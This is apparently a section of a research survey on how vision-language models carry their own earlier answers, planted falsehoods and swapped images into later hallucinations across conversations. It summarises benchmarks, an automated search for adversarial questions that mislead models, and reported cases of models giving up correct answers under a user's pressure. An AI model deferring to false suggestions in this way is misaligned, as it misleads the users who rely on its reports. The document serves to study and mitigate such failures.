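In an ordinary conversation about a photo, the model wrote the earlier answers itself. Tests with planted falsehoods show how much harm they can do, but a model's own answers are often true, and it may treat its own claims differently from planted ones. The pilot by Zhong and colleagues used model-written descriptions but followed up only on the errors in them, so it can't show how an average conversation affects the next answer.

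### Deleting the running dialogue

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions*, tested this by hiding the conversation from the model. In their framework, CEDI, GPT-4o acts as an examiner. It has a scene graph of the image, which lists the objects with their attributes and relations. It invents a user with a goal, such as a driver looking for a parking space, and interviews the tested model about objects that matter to that goal. Each turn uses one of four kinds of question:

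- A regular question asks about something in the scene graph.
- A follow-up question asks the model to confirm or clarify an earlier answer about the same object.
- An adversarial question asks whether a plausible but absent object, attribute or relation is in the image.
- An unanswerable question has a false premise. When the examiner asked about the colour of a cat on a desk with no cat, LLaVA-1.5 answered that it was black.

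The experiment used five open models: InternVL2-8B, InternVL2.5-8B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Gemma-3-12B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. Each model was given either the whole dialogue so far, including its own answers, or each question in isolation. The table gives the average difference the history made.

| Measure | What it captures | Change with history |
|---|---|---|
| MMHal | Severity of hallucination according to a GPT-4 judge, from 0 to 100 | +11.7 |
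| VALOR faithfulness | Share of the objects mentioned that are in the image's labels | −5.6 points |
| Object coverage | Share of the labelled objects that the model mentions | −5.7 points |
| VALOR coverage | The same share, with a language model matching the objects | −6.8 points |
| Graph edit distance | Cost of turning the model's account into the scene graph | +31.7 |

The 11.7% change on MMHal is about 0.7 of a point on the judge's original 0-to-6 scale, which the researchers rescale. It does not mean that 11.7% more answers contained a hallucination. Graph edit distance counts missing content as well as false content, so lower coverage explains part of its rise. Among these five models, the average distance on Visual Genome images ranged from 85 for InternVL2-8B to 162 for Gemma-3-12B. An increase of 31.7 is therefore large, but smaller than the difference between those two models.

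Lower coverage could also make the models look less faithful, because the false share rises when a model names fewer real objects and the same number of false ones. On Visual Genome, three of the five models covered 63.1% of the labelled objects on average, and 22.2% of the objects they mentioned were false. If hiding the history had added 6.8 points of coverage and left the number of false objects unchanged, the false share would have been about 20.5%, a difference of less than 2 points. The measured difference was 5.6 points, so the models probably also named more false objects when they could see the dialogue. The CEDI researchers report that models with access to their earlier answers repeated and elaborated on them instead of describing new parts of the image.

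The effect levelled off early. With the history hidden, 21 to 25% of the objects the models mentioned in a turn were false after the opening turns. With the history visible, the rate started near 26%, reached 30 to 32% within the first third of the conversation and then stayed at about 30%. The researchers describe this as hallucinations accumulating over a long context, but if each error had caused more errors, the rate should have kept rising. The plateau fits better with the *MM-Snowball* finding that removing one early turn hardly changed the outcome.

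CEDI comes close to the counterfactual test but does not isolate the effect of the model's own words. Hiding the history also hides the user's earlier questions, some of which contain false premises. The examiner adapts its questions to the answers it receives, so the two conditions may have included different questions. A follow-up such as "Could you double-check that?" also makes little sense without the history.

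Unanswerable questions were less common than the others but had the highest rate of hallucination per turn. The model was particularly prone to errors on these and on adversarial questions when it could see its earlier answers. To see how much the two kinds contributed, the researchers removed both and retested three of the models. The MMHal score fell from 39.4 to 34.0, but the share of false objects measured by VALOR rose from 22.2% to 24.3%. The user's misleading questions are therefore only part of the problem, and how much they seem to matter depends on the measure.

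CEDI is also a hard test for remedies developed on single captions. SENTINEL, the training method by Peng and colleagues, sharply reduced false objects in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's captions but brought no consistent improvement in CEDI's conversations. Of the four remedies the researchers tried, only RLAIF-V, which trains a model on feedback from other AI models, consistently reduced hallucination.

### Replacing the model's answers with correct ones

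Another way to measure how much a model's own mistakes harm its later answers is to correct them before it continues. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2024) did this in *Multi-Object Hallucination in Vision Language Models*, using a benchmark called ROPE. Each image has red boxes around five objects, and the model picks a label for each from a list of 50. In the student-forcing condition, the model fills in a fixed template, and the labels it has already chosen stay in the prompt. In the teacher-forcing condition, the experimenters replace those labels with the correct ones. They also asked about each object in a separate prompt with no earlier labels.

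The table shows the accuracy of three sizes of LLaVA-1.6 (also called LLaVA-NeXT) on images from outside the training set that each contain five different kinds of object.

| Model size | Own earlier labels | Correct earlier labels | No earlier labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 10.24% | 13.25% | 16.18% |
| 13 billion | 8.37% | 14.80% | 23.41% |
| 34 billion | 14.39% | 17.92% | 30.81% |

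Correcting the earlier labels raised accuracy by 3 to 6 points, while asking about one object at a time raised it by 6 to 16. The model's own mistakes therefore explain between a fifth and a half of the gain from asking about objects separately. The rest comes from no longer having to label five objects together, where even correct earlier labels may lower accuracy somewhat. The effect of the mistakes also varies between models. On randomly chosen objects, MiniCPM-V, another open model, scored 31.77% with its own labels and 31.87% with correct ones.

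Correct earlier text can also mislead a model. Chen, Ma and colleagues tested LLaVA on images in which the first four objects were of one kind and the fifth was different, such as four apples and an orange. After four correct labels, LLaVA's accuracy on the fifth object was close to zero, and nearly all its wrong answers repeated the earlier label. It identified the odd object 23.35% of the time in a separate prompt and 19.16% when that object came first. Like a snowballed error, this one depends on the earlier text, but the earlier labels were all correct and LLaVA was continuing their pattern.

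The same habit of repeating the last label can make correct earlier labels look more useful than they are. When all five objects were of the same kind, correct earlier labels raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 68.16% to 90.33%, because repeating the last label was always right. A fair test of a false answer's effect therefore compares it with a true answer that gives no hint about the next question.

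*MultiVerse* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison over whole conversations. Its benchmark has 647 dialogues of about four turns on charts, diagrams, photographs and other images. GPT-4o wrote the dialogues, and the researchers removed the faulty ones by hand. They tested models with GPT-4o's earlier answers in the context (the oracle condition) and with the model's own earlier answers (the self-prediction condition). GPT-4o also grades the replies, using a checklist for each turn and an overall quality mark.

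The 18 models generally did much better with GPT-4o's answers in the history. Qwen2.5-VL-72B had the largest gap, with a score 44.64% lower when it relied on its own. (This must be a relative drop. The first turn has no history, so the score for that turn should not change, and the average of 47.95 could then fall by at most about 35 points.)

However, much of this gap may come from GPT-4o's answers helping the model, rather than from the model's own text harming it. In the oracle condition, LLaVA-1.5-7B's score rose from 9.10 on the first turn to 31.81 on the fourth, even though the questions were meant to get harder. By the fourth turn it had three good answers from GPT-4o to imitate, and GPT-4o was also the judge. Lee and colleagues suggest that differences in style between Qwen and GPT-4o contributed to Qwen's large gap. The scores also cover mathematics, coding and general quality, so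 a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the model said something false about the image.

VisDiaHalBench, whose dialogues use edited images, includes a condition with no dialogue history, which *MultiVerse* lacks. But when Li and colleagues tested their decoding method, they supplied the false answers themselves, so the comparison again measures the effect of text the model didn't write.

### Ordinary and adversarial questions

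How often a model's own answers harm its later ones depends on what the user asks. *Mitigating Dialogue Hallucination for Large Vision Language Models via Adversarial Instruction Tuning* (Park, Qian and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark called EvalDial. The researchers let the model answer a first question, then asked it a test question and compared its answer with the one it gives without any dialogue. They varied the first question, which can be a general one (such as what the dominant colour is), a random one unrelated to the image, or an adversarial one.

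An automated search produces the adversarial questions:

1. A second vision-language model writes a natural-sounding question about the image.
2. The tested model answers it and then answers the test question.
3. A program measures how far the final answer is from the correct one.
4. The program adds random noise to the second model's internal representation of its prompt, which changes the question it writes. It keeps changes that make the final answer worse and repeats the process.

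The table shows how much accuracy fell on three sets of visual questions, relative to the score without a dialogue.

| Model | General question | Irrelevant question | Adversarial question |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 2.5% | 1.7% | 13.1% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 2.9% | 3.7% | 7.5% |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 18.2% | 35.1% | 37.7% |

For LLaVA-1.5, the average score fell from 53.1% to 51.9% after a general question and to 46.2% after an adversarial one. In the benchmark by Zhong and colleagues, the same model lost 56 points after a planted false description. The experiments used different questions, but such a large gap is not surprising, because the planted description always contradicted the answer to the next question. A model's reply to an ordinary question is often true and may have little to do with the next question.

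MiniGPT-4's performance fell nearly as much after an irrelevant question as after an adversarial one, so most of the drop cannot come from misleading content. All three models also scored lower on captioning after an adversarial exchange. InstructBLIP's caption score fell by 59.6%, compared with 50.4% after an irrelevant exchange. The score measures similarity to human captions, so a change in style could lower it even if the caption was accurate.

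The adversarial results indicate how badly a conversation could go rather than how badly it usually goes, because the search uses the correct answer to look for a harmful question for each test item. When Park and colleagues instead asked GPT-4 to write misleading questions, LLaVA's performance did not clearly drop. The search also selects questions that lead to a wrong final answer, whether or not the earlier answer was false. In one example, the earlier exchange contained the word "red", and LLaVA later gave red as the colour of a person's hair. A true remark about something red could have had the same effect.

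As in CEDI, most of the harm came early, and further turns lowered scores only slightly. On GQA questions, LLaVA scored 49.0% after one adversarial exchange and 48.5% after four. When the exchanges used general questions instead, it scored 55.4% after one and 53.4% after four.

Park and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaVA on conversations that contained such exchanges. Adversarial questions then reduced its accuracy by 5.4% instead of 13.1%. During this training, the model read the misleading answers but did not learn to produce them. Without this precaution, its accuracy on IconQA, a set of questions about diagrams, was 32.8% rather than 47.2%, even with no earlier dialogue.

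### The same claim from different speakers

None of these designs can show whether a model trusts a claim because the claim is its own. Testing this requires keeping the words fixed and changing who appears to have written them. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) did this for text-only arithmetic and logic problems in *The Self-Correction Illusion*.

A chat model receives a conversation as one long text, with labels marking each part as coming from the user, the model, a tool or the system. The experimenters inserted a wrong intermediate result, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into the model's own reasoning. For each setting, they kept 30 problems on which the model continued without correcting the error. They then told the model to check its work. In some runs they also repeated the wrong claim, character for character, in a user's message, a tool's output or a block of text labelled as memory. The table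 shows how often the model explicitly identified the arithmetic mistake.

| Model | Only in its own reasoning | Repeated by the user | Repeated as memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0% | 60.0% | 86.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 16.7% | 43.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (reasoning model) | 76.7% | 93.3% | 93.3% |

At least one of the outside labels brought a significant improvement in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. One of the two exceptions involved GPT-OSS-20B, which already caught most of the mistakes in its own reasoning. Setting the claim apart and giving it an outside label both seem to matter, since repetition alone does not explain the improvement. In Qwen2.5-72B, repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning raised the rate by only 6.7 points. Setting the claim apart with brackets or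 a neutral tag raised it to between 33 and 40%, and the memory label raised it to 70%.

Chen, Su and colleagues conclude that the models could check the claim but seldom treated part of their own reasoning as something to reject. Many recomputed the problem and reached the right answer without mentioning the mistake, so the outside labels hardly changed the accuracy of final answers. In a separate test, however, the label did affect the result. Qwen2.5-72B adopted a wrong claim in its final answer about 83% of the time when the claim appeared in its own reasoning, and at most 3.3% of the time when it came from outside. Adding one sentence that told the model to treat its memory as true and not to verify it raised the rate for outside claims to 70%.

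The experimenters wrote the false claims themselves, so the results show only the effect of a claim's label, not of its real author. Tsui's experiments suggest that the real author matters, because text models rarely caught mistakes they had made themselves, even when he presented these as someone else's. A model that can multiply 5 by 16 will recognise that 96 is wrong once its attention is drawn to it, but a model that misjudged a problem may misjudge it again, whatever the label. Mistakes about images probably include both kinds. LLaVA-1.5 can reject many of the objects it invents in captions, but a model that cannot make out a distant sign will not read it any better when the user repeats the error.

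### Three reasons to defend a falsehood

When a model keeps saying that an image contains a dog it made up, it may be relying on any text in the conversation, staying consistent with its own earlier statements, or agreeing with a user who has mentioned the dog. Changing the conversation should affect the model's answers differently depending on the cause.

| Change | Trust in any text | Consistency with its own words | Deference to the user |
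|---|---|---|---|
| The falsehood moves from the model's turn to the user's | Little change | Fewer errors | More errors |
| The falsehood moves from the user's turn to a document | Little change | Little change | Fewer errors |
| The user challenges a correct answer | No clear prediction | The model keeps its answer | The model gives in |

The *Words or Vision* experiments showed that trust in text can do great damage even when the false text is outside the model's own turn and the model has no need to stay consistent with it. How far a model trusts a text also depends on its apparent source. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested language models on false statements in several languages and found that they objected less often when a statement was presented with a textbook's authority than when it came from a friend. They also objected more often when asked to verify a statement than when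 the user built it into a request for information, so a model may be able to recognise a falsehood and still not object to it. When the models did object, they often mixed agreement with the correction, so a user could easily miss it.

The clearest evidence for consistency comes from the text-only experiments by Tsui and by Chen, Su and colleagues, which changed only who appeared to be speaking. Yang and Jia probed models' internal activations and added evidence from mistakes the models actually made.

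*Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) measures how consistently language models stay in the same state, such as hallucinating, from one turn to the next. Across models and datasets, this persistence correlated with wider separation between internal representations (rank correlation 0.78). This suggests that a model's internal representations can settle into a pattern during a conversation, but the correlation alone does not show whether the model's words or the user's maintain that pattern.

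Pan and colleagues (2026), as reported by Chen, Su and colleagues, found that most instruction-tuned models defer to the user when the two have made conflicting assertions. This is compatible with models correcting a user's arithmetic more readily than their own, because a model may accept the user's word on matters it cannot check and still correct mistakes in those it can check.

CEDI includes examples of models deferring to users about images. Wrong attributes made up 20% of the errors that human annotators marked, and they often appeared in follow-up turns where a model abandoned a correct earlier answer under pressure. In one conversation, the examiner suggested that a sign banned parking from 7 am to 7 pm and asked Qwen3-VL-8B to check. The model confirmed those hours, although the sign showed 8 am to 2 pm. A tendency toward consistency alone can't explain the abandoned answers, because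 it would have preserved them. The model may also have used the examiner's suggestion as evidence because the sign was hard to read, which would mean it relied on the text regardless of who wrote it.

To separate the causes, an experimenter could collect false claims that a model has made about photos but rejects in a new conversation. The experimenter could then put the same claim in the model's turn, the user's turn or an attached document, and follow it with a neutral question. A true sentence on the same subject would serve as the control in each position. This method requires waiting for the model to make suitable mistakes. It is quicker to let the model write something correct and then change the image so that the text becomes false.

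## Replacing the image behind the model's own reasoning

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, made models' own correct text false by changing the image it described. In their test, VisualSwap, a model reasons about one image and reaches an answer. The experimenters then replace the image with a nearly identical one that has a different answer, keep the model's reasoning, and let the model continue.

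In one case, a geometry diagram marked an angle as 60°, and the model correctly worked out that a second angle was also 60°. In the replacement diagram the marked angle was 50°, which makes the second angle 65°. The model wrote that it would check the figure again, then repeated its calculation with 60°.

### How VisualSwap works

The test has 800 image pairs, 200 from each of four collections of visual problems that include charts, geometry diagrams and university-level questions. Annotators used Google's image editor, Nano Banana Pro, to change a detail that determines the answer. The two images in a pair have the same resolution, and the question makes sense for both. Five volunteers each examined 50 pairs and found the decisive difference every time.

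After swapping the image, the experimenters add a sentence to the model's reasoning, such as "Wait, let me check the figure again". They then process the whole input from the beginning with the new image. This leaves no internal trace of the first image, so only the text can preserve information about it. The other half of the counterfactual test is to run the same model on an image with no earlier reasoning.

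The table gives accuracy for four of the models. The Thinking versions write a long chain of thought before they answer, and the Instruct versions answer more directly.

| Model | Version | Without earlier reasoning | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Instruct | 69.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Thinking | 76.0% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Instruct | 79.6% | 61.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Thinking | 84.9% | 36.6% |
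| Qwen3-VL-235B | Instruct | 81.1% | 61.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Thinking | 88.8% | 34.1% |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL-28B | Instruct | 63.3% | 29.0% |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL-28B | Thinking | 79.9% | 19.6% |

(The published tables disagree about which image of each pair the first column of figures refers to. It hardly matters, because no model's accuracy on the two images differed by more than 6.3 points.)

All 15 models in the study did worse after the swap, by 18 to 60 points. The Thinking versions lost more than their Instruct counterparts, and increasing their size did not help. Accuracy also fell as the experimenters kept more of the reasoning, although a longer portion contains both more words and more claims about the old image.

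To test whether the models had looked again but missed a small change, Shi and colleagues replaced the first image with an unrelated one. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking detected the swap in only 35.6% of cases, and otherwise continued with its geometry or chart problem even though the diagram was gone. The Instruct version detected it in 70.4%.

Models often write sentences like the added "Wait" sentence unprompted, and swapping the image at one of those points gave accuracy about as low as before, or lower, so the added sentence does not explain the low accuracy either. The models could still use the new image, since Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking reached 85.4% accuracy when a user asked it to look again in a separate turn. Doubling the attention weights on the image tokens raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's accuracy from 36.6% to 54.8%.

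These results suggest that the models make too little use of the image while they reflect, and some developers have tried to train them to use it more. *Look Again, Think Slowly* (2025), for example, rewards a model for attending to the image. A model that makes little use of the image must be getting its answer from something else.

### How to measure whether a model updates

*Recompute or Reuse?* (Fan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examines which part of the old reasoning supplies the answer. It uses the same 800 pairs with 16 models, including newer ones from the Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 families. Each model first reasons about the edited image and reaches an answer, called the old answer. It then continues with the original benchmark image, which has a different correct answer, called the current answer.

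A pair is eligible for a given model only if that model answers correctly for both images when it sees each one alone. This rule ensures that the old reasoning supports the old answer and that the model can solve the current problem without that reasoning. Of the 12,800 combinations of model and pair, 4,159 qualified. The number per model ranged from 60 for the base version of Gemma-4-12B to 469 for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking.

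Two rates describe what the model writes:

visual update rate = (eligible pairs for which the model gives the current answer) / (eligible pairs)

prior-answer rate = (eligible pairs for which the model gives the old answer) / (eligible pairs)

A separate language model judges whether a reply matches each answer. The two rates may not add up to 100%, because a reply can match neither answer or, rarely, both. If a model gives the current answer for 40 of 100 pairs, the old answer for 45 and something else for 15, its visual update rate is 40% and its prior-answer rate is 45%.

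A third measure, the answer-preference margin, detects changes too small to alter the reply. The experimenters supply each answer in turn and calculate how probable the model finds it. For an answer a with |a| tokens and an input S, which includes the image and all the text so far,

ℓ(a | S) = (1/|a|) × Σₜ log p(aₜ | S, a₁ … aₜ₋₁)

m(S) = ℓ(current answer | S) − ℓ(old answer | S)

Dividing by the number of tokens keeps a long answer from scoring badly merely because it is long. A positive margin means the current answer scores higher. Suppose both answers are single tokens, and the model gives the current one a probability of 0.2 and the old one 0.6. The margin is log(0.2/0.6), or −1.10. If an edit to the old reasoning changes the probabilities to 0.5 and 0.25, the margin becomes +0.69, a shift of 1.79. For single-token answers, a shift of 2 multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by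 about 7.4.

### The old reasoning without any image

Fan and colleagues first checked whether the old reasoning could produce the old answer by itself. They placed the reasoning in the conversation history as a completed reply and had the user ask the question again, either with no image or with the current image. The table shows the three models they highlight.

| Model | Old answer, no image | Current answer, with image | Old answer, with image |
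|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 53.3% | 22.6% | 7.0% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct | 97.2% | 56.9% | 39.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B, instruction-tuned | 92.7% | 88.0% | 4.4% |

Without an image, the 16 models repeated the old answer in 53.3% to 99.2% of cases. This is reasonable when no image contradicts the answer, so these figures show only that the text contains enough to produce it. Only the columns with the image involve a conflict, and the models differ widely there. Gemma nearly always updated its answer, while Kimi kept the old one in two out of five cases. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking gave neither the old answer nor the new one in about 70% of cases, so something besides reliance on its old reasoning must have gone wrong.

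### The sentences that carry the old answer

To find out which part of the reasoning matters, Fan and colleagues divided it into three kinds of text. Evidence sentences report what the image shows or draw conclusions from it, such as "the marked angle is 60°, so the second angle is 60°". The final answer is the closing statement, such as "the answer is B". Everything else is surrounding text. They deleted one kind at a time, without changing the current image or question, and had the model continue its reply. As a control, they deleted surrounding text of about the same length as the evidence sentences.

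| Old reasoning | Current answer | Old answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 14.32% | 78.77% | 8.35% |
| Surrounding text deleted | 15.78% | 77.14% | 8.55% |
| Evidence sentences deleted | 59.54% | 14.55% | 26.50% |

Deleting the evidence raised the visual update rate by 43.76 points over the control and lowered the prior-answer rate by 62.58 points. The visual update rate rose in all 16 models. The margin moved by 2.07 towards the current answer, compared with 0.06 for the control. As the experimenters deleted more of the evidence, the proportion of pairs with a positive margin rose steadily in every model.

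Deleting only the final answer moved the margin by just 0.07, which makes sense if the model can reconstruct that line from the sentences before it. The small change also counts against a simple account in which the model copies its last answer to stay consistent. When the evidence was gone but the old final answer remained, most replies no longer gave that answer.

Fan and colleagues' method of identifying evidence weakens the control. A program counts a sentence as evidence if it contains a number, a mathematical symbol, an answer option or any word from two fixed lists, which include "line", "left", "because" and "so". Most sentences in a worked geometry problem would qualify, so deleting the evidence may remove nearly all the reasoning and leave too little surrounding text to delete in the control. The experiment clearly separates the body of the reasoning from its last line, but it is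 weaker evidence that observations matter more than the other sentences there.

Deleting the evidence also did not restore full accuracy. The visual update rate reached only 59.54%, even though the model had answered every eligible pair correctly from the current image alone. Gaps in the remaining text may have confused the models, since the share of replies that matched neither answer tripled.

The order of the evidence matters too, though much less. Fan and colleagues reversed the evidence sentences, putting conclusions before the observations they depend on. The visual update rate rose by 5.84 points and the prior-answer rate fell by 7.55. The margin shifted by 0.45 towards the current answer, 0.32 more than when they reordered only the surrounding text. The shift was positive in 14 of the 16 models. A disordered argument is harder to follow, but the model can still use the individual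 facts in it.

One experiment suggests that a model stops relying on the image once it has written down the relevant details. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, gave Qwen2.5-VL-32B artificial scenes of coloured shapes. The model first named the quarter of the picture that held a particular object, then counted the objects of a given colour there. While it was reasoning about the count, the researchers replaced its stored representation of the image with that of a scene in which some of those objects had different colours. The model's answers shifted towards the count in the new scene if it had not yet written down the colours, but there was no measurable shift once it had.

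The written colours were correct for the original scene, and relying on them saved the model from reading the image again. Osaka and colleagues point out that the model may also have settled on its answer by then, so the writing might not be the cause. *Seen, Said, or Forgotten?* (2026) studies the question over several turns and finds that a stored reply can replace the stored image only for the facts it states. The evidence sentences in Fan and colleagues' test state exactly the facts that the question requires, which is when a model has the least need to read the image again.

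### What remains after a correction

A model can arrive at the current answer while the old reasoning still affects it. Fan and colleagues examined this with 2,456 pairs for which a model had given the current answer despite the old reasoning. The history in these cases contains two arguments. The older one might start from an angle of 60° and the newer one from 50°. They deleted the evidence sentences from the newer argument, left the old reasoning and the current image in place, and let the model continue. They made the same deletion in matched runs that had never contained the old reasoning.

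The figures show how often the old answer appeared.

| History | New evidence kept | New evidence deleted |
|---|---|---|
| With the old reasoning | 9.81% | 69.01% |
| Without the old reasoning | 1.34% | 7.17% |

The deletion therefore raised the rate by about 59 points with the old reasoning present and by about 6 points without it. The first increase was larger in all 16 models, by an average of 53 points.

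The current image was available throughout, and the models had just read it correctly. Yet they often reverted once their new text about the image was removed and only the old argument remained in writing. This suggests that their corrected answers relied on that new text, with little direct support from the image.

One weakness of the comparison is that nothing in the runs without the old reasoning mentions the old answer, so a model could hardly give that answer except by chance. Those runs rule out the possibility that deleting text simply makes a model unstable. They can't show whether the old evidence is necessary, or whether just mentioning the old answer would have had the same effect on a model whose new argument had many gaps.

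In ordinary use, nobody deletes a model's evidence, so the researchers also left the text intact and continued the conversation. The corrections mostly held when the user repeated the question. Models that had corrected themselves gave the old answer in 1.55% of cases, compared with 0.57% without the old reasoning.

Asking the model for a new calculation was more revealing. For problems with numerical answers, the user asked it to double the result, add one to it or compare it with a threshold. Suppose the first image showed a ruler reading of 4 and the second showed 7. Doubling gives 14 if the model uses the current image and 8 if it uses its reasoning about the first image.

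| First answer after the swap | Old reasoning in history | Result based on the current image | Result based on the old image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current answer | No | 72.94% | 4.64% |
| Current answer | Yes | 53.95% | 4.71% |
| Old answer | No | 76.02% | 8.83% |
| Old answer | Yes | 10.82% | 54.11% |

When the model had kept the old answer, it usually based the next result on that answer. This is snowballing in the fuller sense, because the model derives a new falsehood instead of repeating the first one. When the model had corrected itself, the old reasoning still lowered its score by 19 points, but almost none of the extra errors used the old number. A neutral history with the same number of turns lowered the score by about 6 points, so part of the loss comes from the longer conversation. The rest may come from having two sets of figures in the history.

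The differences within each of these experiments are more trustworthy than the absolute rates. The 2,456 corrected pairs are 59% of all eligible pairs, yet in the deletion experiment models gave the current answer for only 14% when their old reasoning was intact. Fan and colleagues arranged the conversations differently from one experiment to the next and warn against comparing absolute rates across experiments, but that does not fully explain such a large gap.

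### The Fresh-State Attention Firewall

If the model reuses its old evidence because it can read it, a direct remedy is to make it unreadable. The Fresh-State Attention Firewall, which Fan and colleagues propose, does this without training. It works in three steps:

1. While the model writes its first reasoning, the software records where that text begins and ends.
2. The software adds a new user turn that tells the model to answer the same question using only the current image.
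3. While the model reads this request and writes its new answer, the firewall prevents both from drawing on the old reasoning. They can still draw on the image and the original question.

The firewall changes the attention scores, from which the network calculates its weights. For a token q that looks back at an earlier token k,

mask(q, k) = −∞ if q is in the new request or new answer and k is in the old reasoning, and 0 otherwise

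attention weights = softmax(attention scores + mask)

The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and a score of −∞ becomes a weight of zero. Suppose that without the mask, a token's attention weights would be 0.6 on the old reasoning, 0.1 on the image and 0.3 on everything else. With the mask, the weight on the old reasoning is 0 and the other weights grow in proportion, to 0.25 on the image and 0.75 on the rest.

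The mask has to cover the new request as well as the answer, because the request tokens could otherwise carry information from the old reasoning to the answer. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, masking only the answer tokens reduced the rate of old answers by 35 points but also slightly lowered the visual update rate.

Fan and colleagues tested the full method on 1,800 pairs with five Qwen models. Each column lists the figure for ordinary reflection first and the figure for the firewall second.

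| Model | Current answer | Old answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | 23.60% → 42.32% | 41.20% → 9.74% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 49.52% → 65.48% | 27.62% → 5.95% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 15.84% → 35.80% | 56.17% → 1.03% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 59.01% → 74.22% | 19.57% → 1.55% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | 31.80% → 53.77% | 47.21% → 1.64% |
| All pairs | 35.28% → 53.61% | 39.22% → 3.67% |

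The firewall almost eliminated the old answers, but only about half of that reduction became correct answers. Replies that matched neither the old answer nor the correct one rose from 26.06% to 43.17%. The method produced 445 correct answers where ordinary reflection had failed, but lost 115 that had been correct.

Since each model had solved all of its pairs from the current image alone, a firewall that only removed the old reasoning should have come close to 100%. One likely reason it fell short is the limit of 256 tokens per reply, which applied with and without the firewall. A Thinking model often needs far more than that to finish a problem, and the firewall makes it start again. The results would be easier to interpret alongside those of the simplest alternative, deleting the old reasoning and asking again under the same limit.

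### Whether asking again is enough

The firewall includes a new request, which alone might account for the gain. Fan and colleagues tested this on one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. With the request but no mask, the visual update rate rose by 3 points (95% confidence interval −2.25 to +8.24), which is not a reliable gain, and the prior-answer rate rose by 19 points. A simple matching program scored this test. On the main results, at least one of the program's labels differed from the language-model judge's in 26% of replies. But the full firewall still gained 24 points when scored by the program, so the difference in scoring cannot explain why the request alone produced no reliable gain.

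This seems to contradict Shi and colleagues, who found that a user's request to look again restored most of the lost accuracy. They did not run that test on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which may respond less well to such requests than the newer Qwen3-VL models. But the two studies' results also differ for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. It scored 67.5% when Shi and colleagues asked it in a new turn to re-examine the image. In Fan and colleagues' test without a mask, a new turn repeated the question with the current image. The model gave the current answer in only 22.6% of cases, even though they had selected pairs that it could solve.

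The old reasoning can't account for most of that gap, because the model gave the old answer in only 7.0% of cases. Most of its replies matched neither answer, as expected if many ended before the model reached a conclusion. Shi and colleagues' wording may also have helped, because they asked the model to examine the image again, whereas repeating a question gives no sign that anything has changed. A test with the same wording and a generous length limit is needed to settle how much a request alone can help.

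### Text that was true when the model wrote it

In both image-swap studies, the model's earlier reasoning was usually correct for the original image. Fan and colleagues required the original answers in their main experiments to be correct. The model's own text was false about the new image, but it was usually not a hallucination when the model wrote it.

This could make the effect larger or smaller than in ordinary snowballing. The old reasoning is coherent and detailed because the model was describing something it could see, whereas an invented object may come with less supporting detail. Images also rarely change in the middle of a reply, so it is usually sensible for a model to rely on its own recent observations. On the other hand, the eligibility rule selects images that the model reads well, while real hallucinations often concern details that it sees poorly.

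Fan and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test using mistakes the models made on their own, without swapping the image. They collected wrong answers that four models gave to the original benchmark questions, then asked each model to re-examine the problem with its faulty reasoning either kept or removed. The table shows how many answers each model corrected.

| Model | Faulty reasoning kept | Faulty reasoning removed |
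|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 34.7% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 20.8% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 42.3% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | 25.6% | 52.0% |

In this test, the model wrote the text itself, the text had originally led to a wrong answer, and the image stayed the same. Keeping the text lowered the correction rate by 18 to 26 points, so roughly a fifth to a quarter of the original errors persisted because of it. A further 39 to 54% persisted even without the text, which suggests that the model lacked the ability to answer correctly or that the image was misleading. The test does not separate misread images from faulty mathematics, so some of these errors are not hallucinations. Even so, it is better evidence about ordinary snowballing than the larger effects from swapped images.

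VisualSwap also includes cases where the model's reasoning was wrong before the swap. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking answered incorrectly on the first image in 125 pairs. After the swap, it was still wrong on 80 of these, and in 72 of the 80 it repeated the same error. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was following its earlier text. But the two images are nearly identical, so whatever caused the first error may also have caused the second.

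Planted errors are false from the start, unlike reasoning that was true of an image before it was replaced, but the tested model did not write them. In *Analyzing Reasoning Consistency in Large Multimodal Models under Cross-Modal Conflicts*, Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026) inserted false details into reasoning about 100 short videos. GPT-4o wrote several plausible errors for each video, and the experimenters chose the one to which the tested model assigned the highest probability, which makes it closer to a mistake the model might have made. Five models explicitly corrected the error in at most 7% of cases and adopted it in 50 to 93%, depending on the model and the type of error. In most of the remaining cases they ignored the false detail and continued correctly, so the rate of explicit correction understates how often they avoided the error.

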